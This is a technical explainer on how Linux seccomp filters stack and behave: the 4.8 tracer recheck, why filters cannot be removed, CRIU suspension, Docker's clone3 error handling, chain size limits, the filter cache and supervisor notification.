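Sandbox authors could prevent this by blocking `ptrace`, but that also ruled out debugging inside containers. Cook (2016), in *[PATCH] seccomp*, therefore proposed running the filters again after the tracer made its changes.

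Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, agreed that the hole needed closing but wanted a simpler fix. He suggested running the filters after the tracer, so that they would check the final version of the call. This could not work for a filter that returns "trace", because the kernel contacts the tracer only after that filter has run. For that case, he suggested that the kernel might let the changed call through, since the tracer might be doing its own filtering.

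Cook objected that a process could then add a "trace" filter for some harmless call and use a tracer to change that call into a forbidden one. The process could thus escape its old filters by adding a new one, which the minimum rule is supposed to prevent.

Lutomirski replied that a second check would break a legitimate use. A tracer might intercept one call and carry it out by redirecting it to another that the process could not make directly. He added that anyone who uses the "trace" verdict more or less has to trust the tracer anyway. Cook considered such redirection a "mis-feature" that nobody used, and thought it far more important that filters block the calls they are meant to block.

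They also disagreed about the order. Cook wanted seccomp to run before everything else, to expose as little kernel code as possible to a filtered process. Lutomirski answered that the tracing code is exposed anyway as soon as a filter allows one call in a traced process. He added that if the tracer went first, `strace`, a tool that displays a program's system calls, could show which call had caused seccomp to kill the program.

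The kernel ended up with parts of both proposals. On x86, Cook, in *x86/ptrace*, moved the filters after the ordinary tracing stop, as Lutomirski had suggested. This covers tracers that stop a process at every system call. For the "trace" verdict, Cook (2016), in *[PATCH 05/14] seccomp*, added the second check. It works as follows:

1. The filters run, and the smallest verdict is "trace".
2. The tracer may leave the call alone, skip it or change it.
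3. Unless the tracer skipped the call, the kernel reads the number and arguments again from the registers.
4. All the filters run on this new record, and the kernel applies the smallest verdict.
5. If that verdict is "trace" again, the call runs without another stop.

Without the last step, a call that the tracer had approved unchanged would produce another "trace" verdict and go back to the tracer in an endless loop.

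A test in Cook's original patch shows the effect. A process has two filters. One sends `getpid` to a tracer, and the other makes `getppid`, which returns the parent's ID, fail with "Operation not permitted". The process calls `getpid`, and the tracer changes it to `getppid`. The test passes only if the call fails with that error. In a second version, the second filter kills the process for calling `getppid`, and the test passes only if the process dies.

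The Linux man-pages record the change in version 4.8. The kernel documentation's text on tracing still describes the older behavior, but the code in Arcangeli and Drewry's file includes the second check. That check applies only to tracers. When a supervisor tells the kernel to continue with a call, the kernel runs the call without checking it again.

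## Can a filter ever be taken off?

Once the kernel has attached a seccomp filter, no process can use seccomp to remove or edit it, not even the one that installed it or one running as the superuser. A highly privileged process can temporarily suspend another process's filters, but a filtered process cannot suspend its own. If a filter is too strict, the only remedy is to end the process and start a new one.

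### An interface with no way to remove filters

The `seccomp()` system call has four operations, according to the Linux man-pages:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SECCOMP_SET_MODE_STRICT` | Puts the calling thread into strict mode |
| `SECCOMP_SET_MODE_FILTER` | Adds a filter |
| `SECCOMP_GET_ACTION_AVAIL` | Tells the caller whether the kernel supports a given verdict |
| `SECCOMP_GET_NOTIF_SIZES` | Tells the caller how large the kernel's notification structures are |

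Two of these add restrictions and two only return information. An administrator can choose which verdicts the kernel logs by writing to a file under `/proc`, but no file there changes the verdicts.

The main argument for leaving out a "remove" operation is that an attacker could use it. Suppose a web server blocks exec with a filter, and an attacker exploits a bug to run code inside the server. The kernel cannot distinguish the attacker's system calls from the server's own. If the server could remove its filter, the attacker could too, and could then call exec. A password would not help much, because the server would have to keep it in memory that the attacker can read.

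This argument fits the stated goal of Will Drewry, who wrote filter mode, though he did not spell it out when he proposed the mode. Drewry (2012), in *[RFC,PATCH 0/2] dynamic seccomp policies (using BPF filters)*, wanted to reduce the kernel's attack surface, the code an attacker can reach, for projects such as OpenSSH and Chromium. A removable filter would reduce it only until an attacker took control. Three months later, Drewry (2012), in *[PATCH v18 08/15] seccomp*, described adding more filters as a way for a process to "further reduce its access to the kernel", and the patch included no way to restore that access.

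Indan Zupancic gave a more technical reason in January 2012, when he reviewed an earlier version of the code. He summarized one of its rules as "Never remove old filters" and warned that breaking it could corrupt the list. If the kernel deleted a shared filter for one process, other processes' newer filters would still point to the deleted memory, and the kernel could not find and repair those pointers. Drewry agreed and promised to document the rule.

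This explains why the kernel can't delete a shared filter, but not why a thread can't drop its newest one. The kernel could do that safely by moving the thread's pointer back one filter and adjusting the reference counts. The risk of a takeover is therefore the stronger reason for making filters permanent.

### Suspending filters for a checkpoint

Linux does have one way to temporarily suspend filters. It exists for CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a tool that saves a running process so it can resume later. Some of the information CRIU needs is available only to the process itself, so CRIU uses `ptrace` to inject code into the process to collect it. If the process's filters forbid the system calls this code makes, the kernel may kill the process while CRIU is saving it.

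Andersen (2015), in *seccomp: add ptrace options for suspend/resume*, solved this with an option called `PTRACE_O_SUSPEND_SECCOMP`, available since Linux 4.2. While a tracer has this option set on a process, the kernel skips that process's seccomp checks entirely. Only some tracers can set it:

- The tracer must have `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the initial user namespace, the one that exists when the system starts. Administrative powers that apply only inside a container's own user namespace are not enough.
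- The tracer must not be under seccomp restrictions itself, and no other tracer may be suspending seccomp for it.
- The kernel must include support for checkpoint and restore.

The tracer must be unrestricted because otherwise a filtered process with enough privileges could fork a child, trace it and suspend the filters the child had inherited. When Andersen wrote the patch, a tracer could already get around filters by changing a system call after the filter had checked it. He didn't want the new option to depend on that loophole, which Linux 4.8 later closed.

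Suspension leaves the filters attached, and they take effect again as soon as the tracer detaches or dies. A crash in CRIU therefore does not leave the process unrestricted. The man-pages entry for the option adds that a tracer can set it before the process has any filters, which is how CRIU restores a saved process:

1. CRIU suspends seccomp for the new process.
2. It reinstalls the saved filters.
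3. It removes its own restore code from the process's memory.
4. It detaches, and the filters start to apply.

Without the suspension, the filters from step 2 could block the system calls needed for step 3.

This mechanism is safe only if the kernel checks the tracer's privileges every time the tracer sets the option. Horn found that the kernel did this for a tracer that was already attached, but not for one that set the option while attaching. His fix applies the same checks in both cases.

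The option gives a legitimate tracer little new power, because a process with full administrative rights could usually kill the target and start an unfiltered copy instead.

Two other events can look like the removal of a filter. The kernel frees a filter's memory after the last process using it exits, so no running process loses a restriction. If a supervisor closes its listener, the filter stays in place and the calls it refers to the supervisor fail.

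### Freezing the chain

A process can normally keep adding filters, but a filter can prevent this by blocking the calls that install them. Neither the thread with that filter nor any process it creates can then add more.

There are two such calls, `seccomp()` and `prctl()`, and a filter has to handle both. Blocking `prctl()` completely could break programs, because they also use it for unrelated settings. Its first argument is a number that selects the operation, so the filter can block the one that sets seccomp and allow the rest. The rule should compare only the lower 32 bits of that number, because the kernel ignores the others.

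Another thread in the same process cannot bypass the freeze with TSYNC, the flag that applies a filter to all threads. TSYNC works only if the frozen thread's newest filter is also on the caller's chain. In that case, the caller's chain includes the filter that caused the freeze, so the caller can't install a new filter either.

Freezing the chain keeps inner filters from hiding calls from a supervisor or falsely reporting success, but it also prevents useful restrictions. For instance, a browser may try to apply a tighter filter to each helper process it starts. If a container's filter has frozen the chain, the browser can't do this, and it may run with weaker protection or not start at all.

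### Why a filtered process cannot enter strict mode

A thread that already has a filter cannot switch to strict mode, even though strict mode allows only four system calls and is therefore tighter than almost any practical filter. The kernel rejects any request to change from one seccomp mode to the other. It would kill a thread in strict mode if it called `seccomp()` or `prctl()` to make that request.

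In the 2012 review, Zupancic suggested merging the two modes by treating strict mode as a very restrictive filter. Drewry liked the idea but had avoided it because each processor architecture would have needed its own built-in filter. He planned to try it in a later version, but the modes stayed separate. If they had been merged, a process could have added strict mode to its chain like any other filter.

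The separation causes trouble in Docker, which gives containers a filter by default. An old program that requests strict mode there gets an error unless the user turns off Docker's filter. Hill-Daniel (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] seccomp*, proposed a fix in March and posted it again in late May. It would add an internal "combined" mode, in which the kernel applies the strict-mode checks and then runs the filters.

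Drewry replied on June 12 that he had kept the modes apart partly to minimize the checks on every system call. He had expected that anyone who wanted both modes would write the strict rules as a filter of about 80 bytes, which is only ten instructions at eight bytes each. He also worried that filter results would start to affect strict mode, and that developers would have to recheck all the code that handles filter mode, including thread synchronization.

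Andy Lutomirski asked whether the kernel could install such a filter itself whenever a program requested strict mode. Hill-Daniel had already tried this and found it "surprisingly complex", because the kernel had no simple way to install a built-in filter. Lutomirski then pointed out that no filter verdict quite matches what happens when a program breaks the rules of strict mode, so the idea might not be worth the effort. For example, strict mode ends a single-threaded process with SIGKILL, whereas a process killed by a filter appears to have died from SIGSYS.

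Kees Cook questioned whether anyone needed the change. He called strict mode "kinda deprecated" and asked which programs depended on it and why they could not use a filter instead. The bug report contained only a demonstration program, and Cook did not want to make seccomp more complex unless it was absolutely necessary. Hill-Daniel answered that the report came from trying to run an old program in a container, but he no longer had the details.

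On June 15, Hill-Daniel (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, offered a simpler version. It replaced the combined mode with a "strict upgrade" flag and ran the strict checks after the filters. It removed 81 lines and added 68 across the kernel code and its tests. Cook still preferred to change the old program, since the original problem no longer affected anyone. He wrote a small launcher as a workaround for programs without available source code.

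Cook's reply left the existing rule in place. That rule weakens security only slightly, because a filtered process can still get nearly the same protection from a short filter unless its chain is frozen. It affects users of old programs that specifically request strict mode.

### Correcting a mistaken filter

If a filter is too loose, the process can usually add another that blocks the calls the first one missed, but no added filter can loosen one that is too strict. A filter might turn out to be too strict when an update to the C library makes a program use a newer system call that the filter doesn't allow.

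To correct a filter that is too strict, someone has to:

1. fix the rules wherever the launcher stores them;
2. end every process that has the mistaken filter;
3. start replacements from a process that doesn't have it.

At the end of the earlier example, processes A and C had filters F3 and F1, while B, a child of A, had F2 and F1.

| Filter that is too strict | Processes to end | Where replacements can start |
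|---|---|---|
| F1 | A, B and C | The process that started A |
| F2 | B | A, but the new B also inherits F3 |
| F3 | A and C | The process that started A |

The last column assumes that the process that started A has no filters. A replacement for B that is forked from A to correct F2 would also have F3, which the original B never had. If B can't work with F3, the process that started A must fork the replacement, which must then install F1 and the corrected F2 itself.

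Restarts are easier if each child installs its own filter, because the launcher stays unfiltered and can start a replacement at any time. But this also makes the launcher a more valuable target, since anyone who takes it over can start unfiltered processes too.

A restart loses whatever the process had in memory and any connections that only it had open. Saving and restoring the process with CRIU does not normally avoid this problem, because CRIU restores the filters too.

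A process cannot use its filter to stop another process from killing it. Filters check the system calls a process makes, not the signals it receives. When a parent kills its child, the kernel checks the parent's call against the parent's filters. The sender also needs the usual permission to signal the target.

SIGKILL is the reliable choice because the target cannot catch or block it. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)*, it works even on a process that another process is tracing. A signal such as SIGTERM lets the target save its work first, but the mistaken filter may block the system calls the target needs to do so.

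The same applies to time limits. The Linux man-pages warn that a thread in strict mode can still block most signals through `sigreturn`, one of its four permitted calls, so an ordinary alarm signal may fail to stop it. They recommend a timer that sends SIGKILL, or a hard limit on processor time.

Because children keep running with their filters after their parent dies, whoever corrects a mistake has to find and end all of them.

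### What if filters could be updated?

A filter that could change while a process is running would avoid many of these restarts. Such a filter might use extended BPF (eBPF), a newer form of BPF that Linux uses for tasks such as networking and performance monitoring. In 2023, Jia and others proposed using eBPF for seccomp filters.

eBPF programs can use "maps", which are tables in kernel memory that keep their contents between runs. A filter with a map could count a program's network connections and refuse the eleventh, which today's filters cannot do. It could also allow more calls while a program starts up than afterwards. If a process outside the target could write to the map, an administrator could correct a mistake without restarting anything.

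That flexibility would weaken the guarantee that permissions never grow, which holds because A, the set of calls that a chain allows outright, is an intersection of fixed sets. If an update could enlarge A₁, the set that the outer filter F1 allows, A might grow without anyone removing a filter. If only the inner filter F2 can change, A always stays within A₁. But if F1 can change, a single update could loosen the rules for every process that shares it.

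If the target can write to the map, an attacker who takes over the target can loosen its filter. The map would have to be writable only by a process that the target can't control, and that process would need protection of its own.

A safer design would accept only updates that tighten the rules, such as a program's move from its startup rules to stricter ones. This would preserve the guarantee, but an administrator still couldn't loosen a filter that was too strict.

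Linux's documented interface has not adopted this approach, and the Linux man-pages still describe filters in the older form of BPF. If decisions need to change over time, a filter can instead refer system calls to a supervisor, whose answers may differ from one call to the next.

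## What happens when many filters pile up in practice?

A process often runs under several filters that were written independently. A container system supplies one, the application may add a second, and a worker process may add a third. The outermost filter has to allow every system call that the programs inside it need. If it returns the wrong error number, it can break programs that are newer than the filter. Limits on filter size and the time filters take to run cause less trouble.

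### A web server in a container

Suppose Docker starts a container that runs the Apache web server. The filters build up in four steps:

1. runc, the low-level tool that Docker uses to start containers, creates a process that installs Docker's default filter, F1, on itself.
2. This process execs a launcher inside the container. The launcher installs F2, which allows only the calls that Apache makes at some point in its life, and then execs Apache.
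3. Apache's main process reads its configuration, opens a network port and forks worker processes.
4. Each worker installs F3, which allows only the calls it needs to answer requests.

The main process then has the chain F2 → F1, and each worker has F3 → F2 → F1. Docker applies F1 by default, but a standard Apache installation does not include F2 or F3. *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) identifies which calls Apache needs in each phase, and the last two columns below use its results.

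| System call | Purpose | F1 (Docker) | F2 (Apache) | F3 (worker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mprotect` | Change memory permissions | allow | allow | allow |
| `clone` | Create a process or thread | depends on the flags | allow | allow |
| `execve` | Load a new program | allow | allow | refuse |
| `listen` | Start accepting connections | allow | allow | refuse |
| `chmod` | Change file permissions | allow | refuse | refuse |
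| `ptrace` | Trace another process | allow from Linux 4.8 | refuse | refuse |

The workers handle data from strangers, so an attacker is most likely to take over one of them. A worker never needs exec, but F1 has to allow it because the process from step 1 must exec the launcher, which must then exec Apache. F1 also has to allow the calls that install F2 and F3.

If the user has not asked Docker to set the no_new_privs flag, runc must install F1 (step 1) while it still has administrative capabilities. It then gives up capabilities and switches user, so F1 must also allow the system calls needed to do that. If the flag is set, runc can install F1 just before exec.

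Docker's developers cannot predict what a container will run, so their filter has to suit almost any program. According to Docker's documentation, the default filter disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. An Apache worker needs only 79, so F2 and F3 have to block most of the calls it doesn't need.

Some programs need more than F1 allows. For example, a container system running inside a Docker container needs `mount`, which Docker's filter blocks unless the outer container has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. No filter added inside the container can restore the call, so the user has to give Docker a different filter or grant the container more privileges when creating it.

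The service manager systemd, which starts background services on most Linux systems, can apply a filter to each service. If it applied one to the service that starts containers, every container would inherit that filter as a layer outside F1. The filter would have to allow `mount`, which the service needs to assemble each container's file system, even though F1 then blocks the call in ordinary containers.

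### Dropping start-up calls before serving requests

F3 is an example of tightening in stages. A server typically has a short start-up phase, in which it reads configuration files, opens ports and starts workers, and a long serving phase, in which it answers requests. An attacker who sends requests over the network can reach the server only in the serving phase. Ghavamnia and colleagues therefore block the calls that a server no longer needs once it starts serving, a method they call temporal specialization. It works as follows:

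1. A person who has looked at the server's source code names the function where serving begins. In Apache, this is `child_main`.
2. A tool analyzes the source code without running it and builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others.
3. The tool traces library functions to the system calls they make and lists every call that the server can reach from the serving function.
4. A programmer adds code that installs a filter at the start of that function. The filter refuses all calls that are not on the list.

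The second step is difficult because C programs often call functions through pointers, and the analysis has to work out which functions each pointer could lead to. For one pointer in Apache, a standard analysis found 136 possible targets, but the researchers checked by hand and only seven were real. Extra targets don't break the server, but they keep unneeded calls on the list. The tool therefore discards targets whose argument types don't match, and functions whose address the program never stores. For Nginx, another web server, this cut the call graph from 38,200 connections to 11,500. Without this pruning, the tool could not have removed exec from Apache's serving phase. The whole analysis took three minutes for the smallest servers and more than nine hours for Bind, a domain name server.

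The researchers compared their method with library specialization, an older technique that removes library functions a program never uses. An attacker can still make system calls directly after those functions are removed, so the researchers added filters to the older technique for a fair comparison. The table shows how many of the 333 system calls in Linux 4.15 remained available. The last two columns show how many of 1,726 attack programs each method blocked.

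| Server | Calls left, library method | Calls left, start-up | Calls left, serving | Attacks blocked, library method | Attacks blocked, serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 104 | 97 | 923 | 1,249 |
| Apache | 105 | 94 | 79 | 1,097 | 1,466 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 95 | 76 | 919 | 1,248 |
| Bind | 127 | 99 | 85 | 1,258 | 1,341 |
| Memcached | 99 | 99 | 84 | 1,258 | 1,319 |
| Redis | 90 | 90 | 82 | 1,165 | 1,307 |

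The number of system calls a filter removes is a poor guide to how many attacks it blocks. Nginx's filter removed only seven more calls than the library method did, but it blocked 326 more attacks because those seven included `clone` and `execve`. Bind's filter removed 42 more calls but blocked only 83 more attacks.

The researchers also picked 17 system calls that attackers often use and counted how many each method removed across all six servers. Temporal specialization removed 53 in total, 51% more than the library method's 35. Its filters also blocked access to 53 known kernel vulnerabilities (the matching number is a coincidence), 13 of which the library method left exposed.

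The researchers tested the filters against 567 small attack programs from public collections and variants that swapped calls for equivalents, such as `accept4` for `accept`. They counted an attack as blocked if the filter refused at least one of its calls. The test does not cover an attacker who writes new code using only the calls that remain. All six servers kept `socket`, `connect` and `mprotect`. The filters were also much less effective against attacks on files, since servers use files in both phases. For Nginx, they blocked only 125 of 392 attacks in the category that includes file access.

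There is less evidence that the filters never break a server. The researchers sent each server 100 requests and found no errors in its responses or logs, but the Linux man-pages warn that a filter can cause bugs in rarely used code that testing does not reach. The analysis tends to list too many calls rather than too few, which lowers this risk.

Which processes and threads the new filter covers depends on how the server is built. Apache and Nginx install it in their workers, so it does not apply to the main process, which can still fork a replacement if a worker crashes. But the main process keeps its looser filters for as long as it runs. Bind starts its threads before it begins serving, so a filter added when serving begins applies to all of them only if it is installed with the TSYNC flag. The researchers installed their filters through `prctl`, which cannot take that flag.

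The filters also freeze the chain by blocking `prctl` and `seccomp()`, if the server no longer needs them.

### Later work on choosing the calls

Lighttpd and Redis kept exec in the serving phase because of an optional feature that is off by default. *C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) addresses this problem by reading the server's configuration and blocking system calls that only disabled features need. The paper reports that this put 88 known kernel vulnerabilities out of reach, 32 more than earlier methods did.

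Temporal specialization also needs the server's source code and a person to mark where serving begins. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and Göktaş, 2023) removes both requirements by analyzing the compiled program and finding the serving phases automatically. For six popular servers, the paper reports results comparable to those of methods that use source code.

Other researchers have tried to tighten the outer layer. *Confine* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) generated a separate filter for each container from the programs inside it, which put 51 known kernel vulnerabilities out of reach. Each filter is tailored to its container instead of suiting almost any program, but it still has to cover every program in that container.

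An administrator cannot add any of these filters to a process that is already running. To get around this limit, *KubeRosy* proposes using eBPF and the kernel's security module interface, instead of ordinary seccomp filters, to restrict a running container's system calls without stopping the container.

### When an old filter meets a new system call

An allow-list also blocks system calls that did not exist when someone wrote it. That is safer than letting them through, but whoever writes the filter has to choose which error number it returns, and the wrong choice can break programs that would otherwise work.

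Many programs try a new system call first and use an older one if the new one is missing, so they can run on old kernels. They recognize a missing call by the error ENOSYS, "Function not implemented". If they get EPERM, "Operation not permitted", they usually treat the call as present but this particular request as denied, so they do not try the older call.

This caused widespread failures in containers in 2021, when version 2.34 of the C library glibc began to create threads with `clone3`. Docker's default filter did not allow that call and returned EPERM for it. A program failed in the following way:

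1. The program asked glibc to create a thread.
2. glibc called `clone3`.
3. Docker's filter refused the call with EPERM.
4. glibc would have tried `clone` after ENOSYS, but after EPERM it reported a failure to the program.

The filter would have allowed `clone` with the flags that a thread needs. The program would have worked outside the container, or on a kernel too old to have `clone3`. It failed because a container image with the new glibc was running on an older version of Docker.

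glibc could have treated EPERM as a sign that the call was missing, but `clone3` can return EPERM for genuine reasons, such as a process that lacks the privileges to create a namespace. Trying again with another call would have blurred the difference between the two cases.

Docker could not simply allow `clone3` either, because ordinary containers could then use it to create new namespaces. Docker's filter prevents them from doing this with `clone` by reading the call's flags, but it cannot read the flags of `clone3`.

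Docker 20.10.10, released in October 2021, fixed the problem by returning ENOSYS for `clone3` unless the container has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. The error is misleading, since the kernel does have the call, but it makes glibc fall back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can check. Chrome's sandbox uses the same method.

runc also has a more general fix. Linux gives newer system calls higher numbers, so runc finds the highest number that a filter's rules mention and returns ENOSYS for anything above it. Calls below that number get the filter's usual error. This does not help with gaps in the list. On x86-64, `clone3` is number 435 and `faccessat2`, a call that checks access to a file, is 439. A filter that lists `faccessat2` but not `clone3` would still return EPERM for `clone3`, so Docker's filter needs a separate rule for it.

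When filters are stacked, every layer's choice of error can matter, because the newest filter wins a tie between errors. This has two consequences for `clone3`:

- A user who cannot update Docker can work around the problem from inside the container. A launcher can install a filter that returns ENOSYS for `clone3` and allows everything else. The launcher's filter is newer than Docker's, so glibc receives ENOSYS and falls back to `clone`.
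- An outdated filter inside the container can undo Docker's fix. If F2 returns EPERM for every call that is not on its list, Apache receives EPERM for `clone3`, even though F1 returns ENOSYS.

The workaround fails if the outer filter kills the process for an unlisted call, because that verdict overrides any error.

In one case, kernel developers changed seccomp itself. Tracing tools can record when a function in a running program returns, and newer x86-64 kernels use a system call named `uretprobe` for this. The kernel inserts the call into the traced program, so a filter based on the program's own code would not list it. When someone traced a program inside a Docker container, the default filter blocked the call and the program crashed. The code in Arcangeli and Drewry's file now allows `uretprobe` regardless of what the filters return, with the comment "Our single exception to filtering".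 Strict mode also allows it.

A filter can also fail on one machine after working on another. Programs often read the time without a system call, through the vDSO, a small library that the kernel places in every process. On some hardware, the vDSO has to make the real call, and a filter that does not list that call will refuse it. The Linux kernel documentation advises developers to test their programs with a clock setting that forces the real call. It also suggests using the "log" verdict to find out which calls a program needs. In a stack, an administrator could have the outermost filter return "log" for calls that are not on its list, and study the log before making the filter refuse those calls.

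### How many filters fit?

The kernel limits a single filter to 4,096 instructions and a thread's whole chain of filters to 32,768. When it calculates the chain's total, it adds four instructions for each filter already on the chain. According to the Linux man-pages, a filter that would exceed the chain's limit fails to install with the error ENOMEM, "Out of memory".

If every filter has the full 4,096 instructions, the total when a thread installs its nth filter is:

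```
total(n) = 4,096 + (n − 1) × (4,096 + 4)

total(7) = 28,696   fits
total(8) = 32,796   exceeds 32,768 by 28
```

By this rule, seven full-size filters fit and an eighth fails. Without the four extra instructions per filter, eight would fit exactly.

The chain's limit corresponds to 256 KB, at eight bytes per instruction. Drewry had set it at 1 MB in an earlier version of his patch and lowered it during the 2012 review at Zupancic's request. Zupancic also suggested the four extra instructions counted for each filter, which account for the memory the kernel uses for the filter's node and limit how many tiny filters a process can pile up.

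The manual's rule matches the original code, which counted instructions as the process supplied them. Today, the kernel usually converts a filter to the newer eBPF format before storing it. *Merge branch 'filter-next'*, which introduced this step for seccomp, describes an exception for processors whose compiler can handle the old format directly. The limit for a single filter still applies to the original instructions, but Arcangeli and Drewry's code uses the length of the stored program for the chain's limit, which on x86-64 means the converted length.

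Conversion makes a filter longer. The eight-instruction example from the Linux man-pages grows to 15:

| Part of the filter | Original | Converted | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0 | 3 | Clears two registers and saves the address of the call's record |
| Two loads | 2 | 2 | |
| Architecture test | 1 | 2 | The code for x86-64 has its highest bit set, so the kernel loads it into a register first |
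| Two tests of the call number | 2 | 2 | |
| Three returns | 3 | 6 | Each return sets a value and then exits |
| Total | 8 | 15 | |

The number of full-size filters that fit therefore depends on which instructions they contain. Seven fit only if conversion lengthens each one by no more than about 14%. If roughly half of a filter's instructions are returns, 4,096 instructions become about 6,150, and only five filters fit. An eighth full-size filter always fails, because even the smallest increase from conversion puts the total over the limit.

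Ordinary stacks stay far below these numbers. A filter that tested for each of 333 calls separately, with a return after each test, would have about 670 instructions, or roughly 1,000 after conversion. Three such filters would use less than a tenth of the chain's limit.

If a chain fills up, the innermost program cannot install its filter, and it cannot free space because it cannot remove the outer filters. A carefully written program would then refuse to start, but a carelessly written one would continue without its own filter. Sibling processes do not use up each other's space, since the kernel counts only the filters on the caller's own chain.

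### What do the filters cost in time?

Both the man-pages and the kernel documentation warn that each added filter increases the time the kernel spends on checks, but neither gives figures. That time depends on how many filters there are and how each one searches its list.

Suppose F1 lists 250 calls, F2 lists 105 and F3 lists 79, and each filter compares the call number with its entries one at a time. A call at the end of all three lists takes 434 comparisons. If each filter instead halves the range of possible numbers at each step, the same call takes around 25. A busy server may make many thousands of system calls per second, so the difference can matter.

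Linux 5.11 added a cache, written by YiFei Zhu and Kees Cook, that avoids most of this work. In a summary that Torvalds quotes in *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.11-rc1'*, Cook writes that the cache reduces the overhead "for many real-world syscall filters to O(1)", so for these filters the overhead no longer grows with their number or length.

The cache is a bitmap, a row of bits with one bit for each system call number. A bit is 1 if the whole chain always allows that call, whatever its arguments. Each filter has its own bitmap, and on x86-64 it has a second one for 32-bit programs. The kernel fills in the bitmap when a thread installs the filter:

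1. It copies the bitmap of the next older filter. If there is none, it sets every bit to 1.
2. For each call whose bit is still 1, it steps through the new filter's instructions, using only the call number and the architecture.
3. If the filter reaches "allow" this way, the bit stays 1.
4. If the filter reaches any other verdict, or reads an argument or the instruction pointer, the kernel sets the bit to 0.

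The newest filter's bitmap therefore covers the entire chain. When the thread makes a system call, the kernel looks up one bit. If the bit is 1, the call proceeds without running any filter; otherwise, the kernel runs all the filters as before. A single lookup replaces all 434 comparisons in the earlier example, as long as none of the three filters checks that call's arguments.

Bits only change from 1 to 0 as the chain gets longer, for the same reason that the set of allowed calls never grows. The cache never goes out of date, because a filter cannot change after installation. If an administrator could update filters in place, the kernel would have to rebuild the bitmaps of every newer filter that depended on them.

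An outer filter can make calls slower for every process that inherits it. Docker's filter checks the flags of `clone`, so the bit for `clone` is 0 and the kernel runs the full chain each time a program in the container creates a thread. The same applies to `prctl` if a filter reads its first argument to stop programs from installing more filters. These calls are fairly rare, but a filter that checked the arguments of `read` or `write` would slow programs down much more.

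The order of instructions within a filter also affects caching. The kernel doesn't cache a call if the filter loads an argument while checking it, even if the filter would have allowed every value. A filter that loads an argument before testing the call number therefore loses the cache for all calls. A filter can avoid this by testing the architecture and call number first and loading arguments only for the calls that need them.

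Filters can also slow down a program's ordinary computation. Some processors have a flaw called Speculative Store Bypass, which can let code read memory it should not be able to read. If a thread installs a filter without setting the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_SPEC_ALLOW`, the kernel can turn on a protection against this flaw, which slows the thread. Since Linux 5.16, x86 kernels no longer turn on this protection for filtered threads by default.

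## How does a filter hand a decision to a supervisor?

A filter can skip a program's `mount` call and report success, but it cannot mount the disk. User notification solves this by passing the call to a supervisor, an ordinary process that can read the program's memory, apply rules that change over time and act with its own privileges.

The feature came out of work on containers. LXD is a container manager whose developers worked out the first details in early 2017, and Tycho Andersen, a former member of that team, wrote the kernel code, according to Brauner's *Seccomp Notify*. A tracer could already intercept system calls, but a process can have only one tracer at a time. Andersen points out in *seccomp: add a return code to trap to userspace* that if the container manager were the tracer, nobody could use `ptrace` to debug a program in the container. Some older Linux distributions would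 also fail to start in such a container, because their start-up system, Upstart, uses `ptrace` to monitor services.

### From system call to reply

Suppose a filter refers `mkdir`, the call that creates a directory, to a supervisor. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes an exchange that goes roughly like this:

1. The target installs the filter with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_NEW_LISTENER`. The call returns the listener, which is a file descriptor, a number that a process uses to refer to an open file or connection.
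2. The target sends a copy of the listener to the supervisor over a local socket. A supervisor with enough privileges can instead fetch a copy itself, with the system call `pidfd_getfd`.
3. The target calls `mkdir`. The filter returns "notify a supervisor", and the kernel suspends the calling thread before the handler for `mkdir` starts.
4. The supervisor reads the notification from the listener.
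5. To find out which directory the target wants, the supervisor opens the target's memory through a file under `/proc`. It then asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid.
6. The supervisor copies the path from the target's memory and checks again that the notification is valid.
7. The supervisor decides what to do, does it, and sends a reply.
8. The kernel wakes the thread, and `mkdir` returns the result given in the reply.

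The filter takes effect in step 1, before the supervisor has the listener. If the target uses `sendmsg` to send the listener, the filter must not refer `sendmsg` to the supervisor. Otherwise, the call would block waiting for a response from the supervisor, which can't receive the request until it has the listener.

The notification that the supervisor reads in step 4 has four fields:

| Field | Content |
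|---|---|
| `id` | An identifier for this notification, unique for the filter |
| `pid` | The ID of the thread that made the call |
| `flags` | Unused, always 0 |
| `data` | The same record that the filter received, with the call number and arguments |

The supervisor needs the checks in steps 5 and 6 because the target might die or abandon the call at any time. Linux reuses the IDs of dead threads, so the `pid` in the notification could soon belong to an unrelated program, and the supervisor would then open the wrong program's memory. If the notification's identifier is still valid after the supervisor opens the memory file, the file belongs to the right process. The second check confirms that the target was still waiting when the supervisor copied the path.

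The reply must contain the notification's identifier so the kernel can match it to the suspended call. The kernel accepts only one reply to each notification and rejects any others with an error.

### Three kinds of answer

The Linux man-pages include a demonstration program in which a parent process supervises its child's attempts to create directories. The parent's response to each attempt depends on how the directory's path begins.

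| Path | What the supervisor does | What `mkdir` returns to the target |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/x` | Creates the directory and reports success | 6 |
| `/tmp/nosuchdir/b` | Tries to create it, fails and passes on the error | "No such file or directory" |
| `/xxx` | Makes up an error without trying | "Operation not supported" |
| `./sub` | Tells the kernel to run the original call | 0 |

In the first three rows, the supervisor supplies the result, and the kernel never runs the target's `mkdir`. The kernel doesn't check whether the result is true or even plausible. A successful `mkdir` normally returns 0, but this supervisor returns the length of the path, so the target receives 6.

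A made-up result can be more useful to the target than the real one. For example, the `sysinfo` call reports a machine's total and used memory, and in a container it would normally describe the whole host. *System call interception*, from the documentation of Incus, a container manager derived from LXD, describes an option that answers the call with the container's own figures instead.

Calls such as `openat` and `socket` return a file descriptor, a number that has meaning only within one process. If the supervisor opened a file and replied with its own descriptor number, say 5, the target's number 5 might refer to something else or to nothing. Since Linux 5.9, the supervisor can therefore insert a copy of its descriptor into the target. The kernel picks a free number in the target unless the supervisor chooses one. The supervisor then returns that number as the result of the call.

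At first, the supervisor had to insert the file and reply in separate steps. If a signal interrupted the target's call between them, the target was left with an open file whose descriptor the call never returned. Linux 5.14 added a flag that lets the supervisor do both at once.

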